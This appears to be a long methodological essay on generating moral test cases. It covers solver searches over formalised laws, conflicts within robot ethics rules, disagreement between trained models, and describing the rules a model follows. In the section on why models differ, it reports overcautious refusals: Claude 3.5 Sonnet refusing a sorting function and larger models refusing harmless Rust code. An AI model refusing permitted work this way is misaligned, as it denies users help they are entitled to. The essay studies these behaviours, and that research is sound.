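They explain the computation with an invented law. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis (*b*) and no ground for deletion applies. The law then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired (*p*) and that the person has asked for erasure (*e*), without saying whether either is enough or both must hold. The two readings permit keeping the data under these conditions:

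- Either ground is enough: *b* and not (*p* or *e*).
- Both grounds must hold: *b* and not (*p* and *e*).

The search then repeats the following steps:

1. The solver finds a complete combination on which the translations disagree, for instance *b* true, *p* true and *e* false.
2. The procedure discards any fact that the disagreement does not need, leaving a prime implicant. Here it needs all three.
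3. It records this set of facts as an "edge case", excludes every combination that contains it, and returns to the first step.

The second round finds *b* true, *p* false and *e* true, and the third finds nothing. One edge case becomes a story about a hospital that has a legal basis for keeping a patient's records. The retention period ended last month, but the patient has not asked the hospital to erase the records. May the hospital keep them?

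Real provisions produced many more edge cases, up to 58,283 for one pair, so Vernie and Grabmair had to select a subset. They dropped pairs whose trees used different operators at the root. They traced each remaining edge case to its root cause, the deepest condition on which the two trees must already produce different results. In the invented law, this is the condition that the organisation has to delete the data. They grouped edge cases with the same root cause and the same structural difference there, and kept the one in each group that fixed the fewest facts, since it allows the most general story. With a limit of 25 per provision, this left 148 representative cases. Claude Opus 4.6 turned these into short stories, but nobody tested whether the stories kept the intended facts.

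Such grouping would help with moral rules too. A judge model's errors are scattered over many cases, and a person has to find them one by one. A wrong "and" in a formula can create thousands of false divergences, but because they share one cause, correcting the formula removes them all.

Vernie and Grabmair discuss two of the 148 cases in detail. In the first, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits such systems but makes an exception for labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired" biometric datasets or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The translations differed on whether "lawfully acquired" also limits the part about law enforcement. In four of the nine, law enforcement is a separate exception, and the system is permitted. In four others, the data must also be lawfully acquired,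 and the system is prohibited. The ninth did not contain this choice.

An even split between models is weak evidence that a law is ambiguous, because models can share misreadings. People also disagree about the same clause, which is stronger evidence. Vernie and Grabmair cite European Commission guidelines that treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, and a statement by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that argues for a narrower reading.

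The second case concerns an EU directive on unfair contract terms, which covers terms the parties have not individually negotiated. Maria joins a gym whose manager makes up a clause on the spot, limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500. She has no chance to change it, and the gym cannot prove that she negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's translation counted a term as "not individually negotiated" only if the business had drafted it in advance *and* could not prove negotiation, so it did not classify the clause as unfair. The translations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of these conditions and classified it as unfair. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's version is wrong, because the rule about proof is a procedural safeguard, not an extra requirement.

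Both disagreements are about whether a condition needs "and" or "or". The solver treats them alike, and only someone who reads the law can tell that the first comes from a difficulty in the statute and the second from a mistake in the translation. Similarly, if two translations of a moral rule disagree, the rule's author should decide which is right before anyone compares the rule with a rival.

In the gym case, the translations by Kimi and GLM-5.1 also shared an error. Both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", although the directive gives it only as one situation in which that is true. GLM-5.1's version still reached the right answer here. A search for disagreements cannot find an error that both translations share, so a few cases with known verdicts are still necessary.

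Checking whether two translations look alike is no substitute for computing where they disagree. Among the pairs with some disagreement, the number of edge cases had almost no relation to how much of the trees matched. Graus (2026) found something similar in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, which compared GPT-5.1's translations of Dutch environmental law with the official versions. Translations with a very similar structure could still give different results, and on average the generated versions matched the official ones on only 51% to 53% of test scenarios.

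### Conflicts inside a single set of rules

Engineers already use solvers to check ethical requirements for machines. They write the requirements as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, in a restricted language built from "when", "then" and "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) argues that simple classical logic can represent these rules, though those with deadlines also need a way to represent time.

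Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a care robot whose rules can conflict. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to call for four minutes after a fall if the user does not agree. If the alarm sounds one minute after such a fall, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but may not call until four minutes after it. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict.

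In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), Feng, Townsend and colleagues checked 233 such rules for nine systems. Teams that included ethicists, lawyers and engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The solver still found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, and the teams, who co-authored the paper, accepted all 20 as relevant. The method does not detect every such conflict, so there may have been more.

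Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 recorded features of the surroundings. Feng and colleagues conclude that the rules conflict only in very limited circumstances, but the small number of features alone does not show this. If a conflict requires three yes-or-no features to have particular values, one in eight combinations of their values still meets that requirement. The small number does help explain why people missed the conflicts, since there are 4,060 ways to choose three features from thirty.

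These checks look for situations in which nobody could obey all the rules. Such situations do not matter for rivals such as A, B and C, but when a candidate consists of several principles, the checks can find conflicts among them before you compare the candidate with others.

Language models can also help explain a solver's output, which is hard to read. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a model turn each conflict into a plain-language scenario with suggested repairs. Two groups of experts resolved all four problems in a set of rules with the tool, and two of the four without it. This result is encouraging at most, because there were only two groups.

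### What the symbols hide

The solver's guarantee covers only the facts on the list and the formulas it receives. If someone translates rules N and W using a single symbol for "harm", the two formulas will be identical, and the solver will prove the rules equivalent.

Each of the four harms (bodily harm, distress, loss of reputation and loss of income) can have its own symbol, as can each of the two exceptions (agreement and sparing the person a worse harm). The rules then depend on six facts and disagree on 7 of the 64 combinations. These 7 reduce to three prime implicants, one each for distress, loss of reputation and loss of income. The solver can also prove that W never permits a combination that N forbids. Earlier, the only basis for this was the wording of the two rules.

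The symbol H leaves a similar question open. Two people may both accept rule B but disagree about whether a broken wrist is serious harm. Their formulas are identical, so the search finds no case about a broken wrist. You can divide H into several kinds of harm, but to choose the kinds you need to suspect already where the disagreement lies. A generator writing cases freely might include a broken wrist without anyone having thought of it.

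Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, found that choices of this kind, more than mistakes in the logic itself, caused most of the failures when models translated European data protection law into formal rules. Their system treats any fact missing from a scenario as not established. Applied to promises, this would mean that a story that did not mention a release would count as one without a release. That is often a reasonable reading, but it turns missing information into a definite answer.

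A formula can safely leave out a fact that neither rule depends on, because that fact cannot make the rules disagree. Problems arise when the formula omits a fact that matters to a rule as its author understands it. The care robot's rules also omitted such a fact. They required a fallen user to agree before the robot called for help, so it could not call for a user who was unconscious. Calinescu and colleagues had to add a fact recording whether the user was responsive, and the robot then needed a way to detect this.

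The formulas also leave much of the work to the person or model writing the story. In Ross's exchange with his critics, the hard part was making G true even after counting the damage to trust. The solver just assumes G, so the generator still has to invent a situation that makes it true, like that of the two dying men, or readers may reject the case for the same reason Ross's critics did.

Fixing the list of facts before anyone translates the rules makes the formulas easier to compare and avoids the matching step that Vernie and Grabmair needed. In Graus's experiment, giving the model the inputs and outputs in advance made the structure of its translations 37% to 54% more similar to the official ones. But whoever writes the list decides which differences the search can find.

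Handling each rule in a separate call is safer, as it is with verdicts. The instructions also matter. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a model to translate moral dilemmas for the Z3 solver, and its prompt includes the instruction that the two duties should be mutually exclusive "when possible", so a conflict the solver finds may have come from the prompt.

The word "unless" needs careful translation. Under one SLEEC rule, a robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but must open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reports that earlier translations treated "unless" as "or", which led to logical inconsistencies. The translation has to make the second exception override the first, or the robot may get contradictory orders when a user is both undressed and highly distressed.

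Solvers and free generation can fill some of each other's gaps. You can give the generator each combination that the solver finds and ask for several stories about it. You can also take a pool of freely written cases, have a model list the facts in each one, and compare the formula's verdict with that of a judge who has read the full rule. Listing the facts will introduce errors. In *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), human checkers found faults in about 19% of 400 translations of Reddit comments into symbols. Still, a repeated mismatch is worth investigating. If the formula for rule A forbids breaking a promise made at gunpoint, but the judge keeps answering that the rule does not settle the case, the list of symbols probably needs one for whether the promise was voluntary.

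## Using disagreement between trained models to find cases

Someone has to write the candidate rules before a search with judge models or formulas can start. Trained language models are another source of rival rules, because different models may have learned different rules, most of them unwritten, for giving advice about promises, lies and dangerous requests. You can look for those differences by giving several models the same case and keeping it if they handle it differently.

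For example, you could ask several models, without giving them a rule to apply, whether the piano in case 3 should go to the school the dying man chose. If one model's answer is to keep the promise and another's is to pick the school that would use the piano more, the case reveals a difference in what the two models have learned, although you don't yet know what that difference is.

A model's own answer to a case is what you want to measure, so it can't be wrong in the way a judge model can be wrong about what rule B implies. The answer can still vary by chance or with the wording of the question. Two models can also answer differently for reasons unrelated to moral rules, such as one of them misunderstanding the case.

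### A survey of forced choices

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models a survey of moral dilemmas called MoralChoice, based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". GPT-4 wrote the easy cases, each with one acceptable action and one that breaks a rule, and 687 passed checks by the researchers and paid annotators. For the hard cases, the researchers wrote 100 examples by hand and used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to produce more. They kept 680 out of 2,000 after removing duplicates and incoherent stories. In one of these, your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her die.

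Each model had to choose between two actions. The researchers worded the question in three ways: choose A or B, repeat the action you prefer, or say whether you prefer the first action to the second. They also swapped the order of the actions, which made six versions, and collected ten answers to each version of a hard case. The likelihood of an action is the share of answers in which the model chose it, averaged over the six versions.

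Two models *strongly disagree* on a case if they choose opposite actions, each with a likelihood of at least 75%. If all sixty answers are usable, each model has to choose its action at least 45 times. This threshold excludes models that waver and models that always pick whichever action comes first, since swapping the order gives each action a likelihood of 50%. The precaution was necessary because some of OpenAI's smallest models answered each version of a question confidently but changed their answers with the order or the wording.

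On the hard cases, four of the commercial models (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) mostly agreed with one another. The likelihoods for each pair had a correlation of at least 0.75. But Scherrer and colleagues give two cases on which GPT-4 strongly disagreed with the other three.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but people rarely want them from a chatbot. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work by Liu and others in which models' priorities shifted between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Two models that disagree about a case in a survey may therefore agree about it in conversation.

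### Free replies to value conflicts

Zhang and colleagues let the models reply freely. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 pairs at random from the roughly 5.5 million possible. For each pair, a generator wrote a user request that forced any reply to favour one value over the other.

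One request set "social equity" against "business effectiveness". It asked whether an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas should charge the poor areas less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Neutral requests like this often let a model avoid taking sides, so the generators also wrote two slanted versions of each, one strongly favoring each value. The user in a slanted request has already made up their mind, so a model can only object openly. Three versions of 150,000 requests would have made 450,000, but the generators refused or did not finish some, which left just over 410,000.

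Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are for models that their developers have since replaced.

A judge model gave unreliable ratings when asked directly to score replies from 0 to 6. So for each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote two scales, one for each value, with a sample reply strategy at every point. A judge then matched each of the twelve replies to the nearest strategy on both scales.

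If a case meets the disagreement score's threshold of 1.5, at least two replies differ by 3 points or more, because a standard deviation cannot exceed half the range of the ratings. Either one of these replies is neutral and the other extreme, or they fall on opposite sides of neutral.

About 300,000 of the requests were distinct enough to draw different behaviour from the models. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of them, and the models split widely on more than 70,000. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 43,960 high-disagreement cases.

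Some of these splits may not reflect stable differences between models. The score uses one reply from each model, whereas MoralChoice used sixty answers. Scoring two replies from the same model to the same request would have shown how much disagreement chance alone produces. The published grading prompt also lists each reply under the name of the model that wrote it, so the names could have affected the judge's scores.

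Still, the differences followed some patterns. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often differed from at least nine of the other eleven models, but for opposite reasons. For example, Grok wrote an unrestrained comedy routine about suicide, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to provide a simple sorting function because the user needed it for an assignment. A high score doesn't show how the unusual model differed, so someone has to read the replies.

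### Whether disagreement reveals a fault in the rules

Zhang and colleagues wanted to use these cases to find faults in written rules. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a long document called the Model Spec, which Liao and colleagues simplified for their tests. If the Model Spec contradicts itself or leaves a question open, models trained on it might settle the question differently, and their disagreement would point to the faulty passage.

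To test this, they gave three evaluators (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole Model Spec, a request and one OpenAI model's reply. Each evaluator labelled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply counts as flagged in the table if at least two evaluators labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 cases.

| Replies from the five OpenAI models | Random cases | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
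|---|---|---|---|
| None flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the last row, because when every reply to a case fails, it may be that no reply could pass. They sorted the cases by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, and found that all five models failed on 9.7% of the cases with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. They conclude that high disagreement "strongly predicts" problems in the specification, and later papers such as *Mind the Gap* (2026) repeat the claim.

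The correlation is real, but its size is uncertain. The increase from 1.1% to 5.1% is based on counts of 11 and 51 cases, and a standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.4 to 8.8.

The meaning of the correlation is less clear. In 77% of the cases on which OpenAI's models disagreed, the evaluators flagged some of the five replies and accepted others. A perfectly clear rule that some models fail to follow would produce this result. Unanimous failures also rose roughly in proportion to failures overall. All five replies failed in 4.6% of random cases with at least one flagged reply, and in 6.2% of such cases in the last column. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

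Zhang and colleagues respond that if the models try a wide variety of replies, at least one should comply, so unanimous failure should become rarer as disagreement grows. It didn't, which is some evidence for their view. But high-disagreement requests may be more provocative, so every model might do worse on them even under a flawless specification.

The word "violation" can also mislead, because the flagged replies include those that the evaluators called ambiguous. The percentages therefore combine two different faults, specifications that are unclear and specifications that make compliance impossible.

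The evaluators are also language models, and they often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 replies, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. On average, pairs of evaluators agreed on about 72% of replies. If they had flagged replies at random at their average rate of 40%, they would have agreed on 52%, because 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Fleiss's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved. It is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate.

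They attribute most of this to different readings of the specification. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the reply because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate. I think the evaluators' disagreement is better evidence of an unclear rule than the disagreement between the original replies, because both evaluators were given the specification. But the specification was long, and Liao and colleagues found that judges often read a rule differently when it appears among many others.

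### Other reasons why models differ

Several examples in the same study have explanations that don't involve the specification:

- Safety filters. Claude 4 Opus refused to write a study plan for synthetic biology, and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote one. Zhang and colleagues trace such refusals to a separate classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus to block dangerous biology. The two models may have learned the same rule.
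- Training and ability. Some larger models refused to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word names an ordinary feature. Smaller models recognised the request as harmless.
- Style. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The evaluators accepted every reply.

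Zhang and colleagues regard the last example as a gap in the specification, which doesn't distinguish the more helpful refusals from the others. But an author might leave such choices open on purpose.

Zhang and colleagues answer the rival explanations mainly by comparing models that share a specification. Disagreement between Claude and GPT could come from the two companies' different rules, but OpenAI's five models all share the same specification. In their summary of the work, they argue that models trained on similar principles "shouldn't diverge dramatically" unless those principles contain contradictions or ambiguities.

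This comparison rules out only one rival explanation, because OpenAI's five models differ in size and in how OpenAI trained them. Removing near-duplicates left 21,953 high-disagreement cases for o3 and o4-mini, but 10,160 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. If both pairs learned from the same document, faults in that document cannot explain why one pair disagreed about twice as often. According to the summary, specification gaps may not be the only cause of the differences.

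The models may be based on different versions of the specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that OpenAI revises its specification and its models on separate schedules, and that the version behind each model is unknown. A model can also break a clear rule because its training lags behind the specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the specification a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. Audits such as *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* use violations to measure how well models follow the text.

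Xie and colleagues also note that comparing models misses any fault that all the models handle in the same way. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec included the principle that "no topic is off limits".

Xie and colleagues instead search the text for conflicts. They split the August 2026 version into 405 rules, grouped the related ones and had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs that no single reply could satisfy. For each pair it reported, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. Two reviewers confirmed 5 of its 13 reports. Without those requirements, the model reported 221 conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed 3.

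In one confirmed case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", to feed into a program. One rule requires the model to return the translation without comment, while another requires it to point out false premises. If every model translated the sentence without mentioning the error, comparing their outputs would not reveal this conflict.

Xie and colleagues counted five conflicts, whereas Zhang and colleagues report thousands of problem cases. Both counts could be right, because one contradiction can produce thousands of cases, and Xie and colleagues did not count rules that are merely vague.

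Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find cases worth reading, but it doesn't show why the models disagree. You can narrow down the cause by rewording the question and asking each model again, which reveals answers that vary by chance or with the phrasing. You can also give both models the relevant passage and ask them to apply it. If their verdicts now match, the passage is probably clear and the original difference came from something else, such as training or a filter. If they still conflict, the passage's wording is a more likely cause.

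### Ranking a model's values

If models really follow different rules, their past choices should help to predict new ones. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a researcher writing as Tim tested this with the data from Zhang and colleagues. The study treats each request as a contest between two values, which a value wins if the model's reply favours it more. A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula behind chess ratings, then gives each value *v* a strength θ(*v*). Apart from an adjustment for slanted requests, the chance that value *a* beats value *b* is

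1 / (1 + e^−(θ(*a*) − θ(*b*)))

For Grok 4, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41. The gap of 7.10 implies that dramatic craft should win more than 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, the gap is 1.73, which implies a win rate of about 85%.

Tim fitted the strengths to 90% of each model's contests and used them to predict the other 10%. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

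A harder test covered twenty pairs of values and the four models whose choices were easy to predict. It used longer conversations, in which an automated auditor tried to bring out one value or the other. The rankings predicted each model's behavior better than chance, but they predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models. Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values. This generally did not change whether the model refused, though Grok 4 became more willing to comply on one set of questions, possibly by chance.

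These tests were small, and Tim calls the post an interim note, but the results suggest that a ranking captures something real about some models. However, a ranking gives each value one strength regardless of the situation, so it cannot express a rule such as "keep your promise unless breaking it prevents serious harm". That rule places keeping promises above helping people in some cases and below it in others.

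### Describing the rule behind the disagreements

Asking each model to state its rule would be simpler, but the answer might not match what the model does. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities when assessing abstract statements with their priorities when facing concrete conflicts. The priorities changed between the two settings, and for a typical value about eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction.

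A description therefore has to come from the models' behaviour. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method for two models that have answered the same prompts:

1. A language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences.
2. A program groups similar differences.
3. A language model summarises each group in one sentence, such as "gives advice that is unethical or harmful".
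4. The method attributes that behaviour to whichever model showed it more often in the group.

They then tested each sentence on 500 new prompts. A sentence's *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour it describes appears, and its *accuracy* is how often it identifies the right model in those cases. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the sentence about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%. Moral exceptions will often have low frequencies too, because a rule about promises to the dead, for example, matters in very few conversations.

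Many of the differences found were in length and format. A preview version of one Gemini model, for example, put tables in 13.9% of its replies, while the stable version did so in 0.7%. Reducing each reply to its verdict and reasons before comparing the replies can remove some of these differences.

The choice of prompts also limits what the method can find. Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, but the method missed this assumption because few of their prompts could reveal it. Cases on which the models already disagree should be a better starting point than ordinary conversations.

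A description can also predict well without being right. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gemini model with an identical copy instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. A language model read about twenty pairs of replies on one topic and proposed a sentence describing the difference. A second model used that sentence to score new replies without being told which copy had written them.

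They measured success by the chance that a reply from one copy scored higher than a reply from the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.94 for new replies on the same topic and 0.88 on other topics. In every run, at least one topic produced a sentence that matched the hidden persona, and on average 65% of topics did. Sentences that did not match still scored 0.90 on their own topic and 0.82 on others. Pope and colleagues explain that these sentences usually described a related but less specific trait.

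The same thing can happen with moral rules. Suppose one model allows you to break the promise about the piano and another does not, and they split in the same way on thirty similar cases. Two descriptions of the first model would fit equally well:

- Promises to the dead do not bind.
- A promise binds only if someone could find out that you broke it.

In all thirty cases the other person is dead and nobody else heard the promise, so you need new cases in which only one of these things is true.

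| Case | Promises to the dead do not bind | Only a detectable breach counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dead man, no witnesses | permitted | permitted |
| Dead man, family heard the promise | permitted | forbidden |
| Living friend who will never find out | forbidden | permitted |

If the first model permits breaking the promise in the second case and forbids it in the third, the first description could still be right. If it forbids both, neither description is right, and the model's answers may depend on death and secrecy together.

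The test cases must not be used to write the description. In data like that of Zhang and colleagues, the neutral and slanted versions of a request should either both be test cases or both be used for writing the description. Otherwise, the test will contain near-copies of what the describing model has already read. The more descriptions you try, the more are likely to pass by luck. Pope and colleagues use a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

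You can then turn a description that survives into a candidate rule by writing out its exceptions and scope. A judge model applies the rule to new cases, and you compare its verdicts with what the original model does. If they differ, either the description is wrong or the judge has misapplied it, and a person should read the case. If they match, you can compare the rule with A, B and C as you would one written by a philosopher.

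## Keeping the generated cases diverse

The thirty piano cases could not show which of two descriptions of a model was right, because death and secrecy went together in all of them. Machine searches tend to produce collections like this. If you repeatedly ask a language model for a case, it writes variations on a few stories, and keeping only the cases on which rules disagree can narrow the collection further.

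### How much models repeat themselves

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a Franz Kafka story in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In 50 of 100 continuations, the policeman told him to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery appeared in 16. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's own ending, in which the policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. Xu and colleagues also found that the same plot elements recurred in stories by different models.

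*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and compared these by cosine similarity. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, so a second generator may add less variety than you would expect. Min-p sampling, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety, still left 61% of pairs above 0.8.

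These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but nobody has measured how similar answers written by people would be.

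Counting the ideas themselves is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, but most were rare, and many appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. A generator may therefore be able to produce ideas that its usual prompt seldom elicits.

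Models' explanations of moral judgments also draw on a narrow range of values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared how people and models explained their judgments of 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in models' explanations, but only 35.2% of those in people's. The study did not test invented cases, but a generator with the same tendency would probably build its cases around the same few values.

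### Why filtering for disagreement makes this worse

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 cases about promises: 900 ordinary appointments, 80 emergencies, 15 releases and 5 promises to the dead. Rules A, B and C agree on the ordinary appointments, so the filter removes them. This raises the share of emergencies from 8% to 80%.

You can express this as an effective number of kinds, which Schaeffer and colleagues also use for metaphors. To calculate it, raise e to the power of the entropy, measured with natural logarithms. Three equally common kinds give 3, while three kinds with shares of 80%, 15% and 5% give about 1.85.

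If you then show the generator some successful cases as examples, four out of five will be emergencies, and it will write more emergencies. A loop that stops at the first conflict has the same weakness. A and B disagree in every emergency, so the loop can succeed each time without trying any other kind of case.

### Wording, setting and reason

Cases can differ in wording, setting, or the reason the rules disagree. The table shows the injured-stranger case changed in each of these ways.

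| Change to the case | What differs | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Injured" becomes "badly hurt" | wording | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| A colleague collapses on the way to a meeting | setting | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Nobody is hurt, and your friend cancels because she would rather sleep | reason | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

When you are choosing between rules, what matters most about a case is the reason the rules disagree on it. A hundred cases about an injured stranger count as one divergence, because the first is enough to test rule A and the rest don't help you choose between B and C. That choice needs a different kind of case, such as the promise to the dead man.

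A few repetitions are still useful, because three or four emergencies in different settings show whether your answer depended on a detail, such as the victim being a stranger. If it did, the list may need another rule, one that treats strangers and family differently. That detail, which seemed to be only part of the setting, would then be a reason for the rules to disagree.

The pattern of verdicts is a convenient first label for why the rules disagree, because you already have it, but it is sometimes too coarse. Cases about distress, reputation and income all produce the same pattern under rules N and W, though they concern different clauses. When the pattern is too coarse, you can ask a model which fact makes the verdicts differ, and test its answer by changing that fact. For example, if the model names the stranger's injury, you can reduce the injury to a scratch, and B and C should then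 forbid missing lunch, as A does. If the judge's verdicts still conflict, the label is wrong or incomplete.

### Seeds from a grid

With a grid, you decide what each case is about before the generator writes it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) takes its first axis from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has a positive and a negative side, such as care and harm, and the paper uses these ten sides singly and in 40 pairs drawn from different foundations. The second axis has four social domains: personal relationships, work, society's institutions, and people outside one's own group. Crossing the 50 entries on the first axis with the four domains gives 200 cells.

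GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short cases for this grid. An automatic check rejected 7% of them, and Kilov and colleagues selected 1,000 of the rest, aiming for at least five per cell. Four cells, mostly involving sanctity, had only three or four cases to choose from, a shortage that would be easy to miss without a grid. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports a similar shortage in scenarios written by GPT-4o, where care and fairness were better represented than sanctity.

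Within each cell, Kilov and colleagues preferred the clearest examples of the moral concern, whereas a search for divergent cases would select for how much the rules disagree.

Another kind of grid starts from values that tend to conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* combines 12 opposed pairs, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, with public, professional and personal settings to make 36 templates. GPT-4o wrote 1,440 questions from these templates. Zhang and colleagues drew their pairs of values at random, which covers far more topics but will include pairs that rarely conflict.

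To check for variety, the Schwartz study compared the questions within each group of five by their shared words, giving rare words more weight. The average similarity was 0.188, which the study takes as evidence of sufficient diversity. This score shows only that the wording varied. The five questions in each group contained the same conflict by design, because they came from one template. A hundred cases about an injured stranger could therefore pass the same test if their wording differed enough.

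*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a grid meant to avoid "superficial rewordings" of one template. It has four axes: the moral tension, the social relationship, the area of life and a complicating factor. The procedure then kept only the dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed enough, so a grid that was full at the start could still have had empty cells at the end. Counting the cases in each cell again after filtering would show any gaps.

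For the promise rules, the first axis could be the four combinations of facts on which A, B and C disagree, and the second could be five relationships. Ten requests for each of the 20 cells would make 200 requests. A few cells may be hard to fill because, for example, someone who has died can no longer release you from a promise.

A grid helps only if its axes match the differences you are looking for. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) tested an AI customer-service agent before and after deliberately introducing faults. One fault made the agent transfer every customer to a person. In the retail version of the test, the generator had listed 30 requirements, none about transfers, so the grid had no cell for this fault.

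Yadav also compared samples of 30 scenarios from the airline version. Samples with only routine scenarios detected none of seven faults, while samples that also included unusual and awkward ones produced 6 detections in 140 trials, 5 of which were for the transfer fault. This is thin evidence that variety helped, and it came from scenarios likely to provoke a transfer. Similarly, a set of promise cases could cover every combination of job and country and still involve an emergency every time.

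### Telling the generator what to avoid

You can also show the generator its earlier cases and ask for something different. A list of one-line summaries of the reasons works better than the full stories, because it takes less space and the generator is less likely to copy the stories' details. Telling the generator not to use an emergency prevents more repetition than telling it not to mention a cyclist.

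Schaeffer and colleagues tested a related instruction, which asked models to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. They also tried telling the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Both prompts made the embeddings more varied. Among answers that a model could assign to a single idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. Part of the increase in measured variety may therefore come from different wording rather than different ideas.

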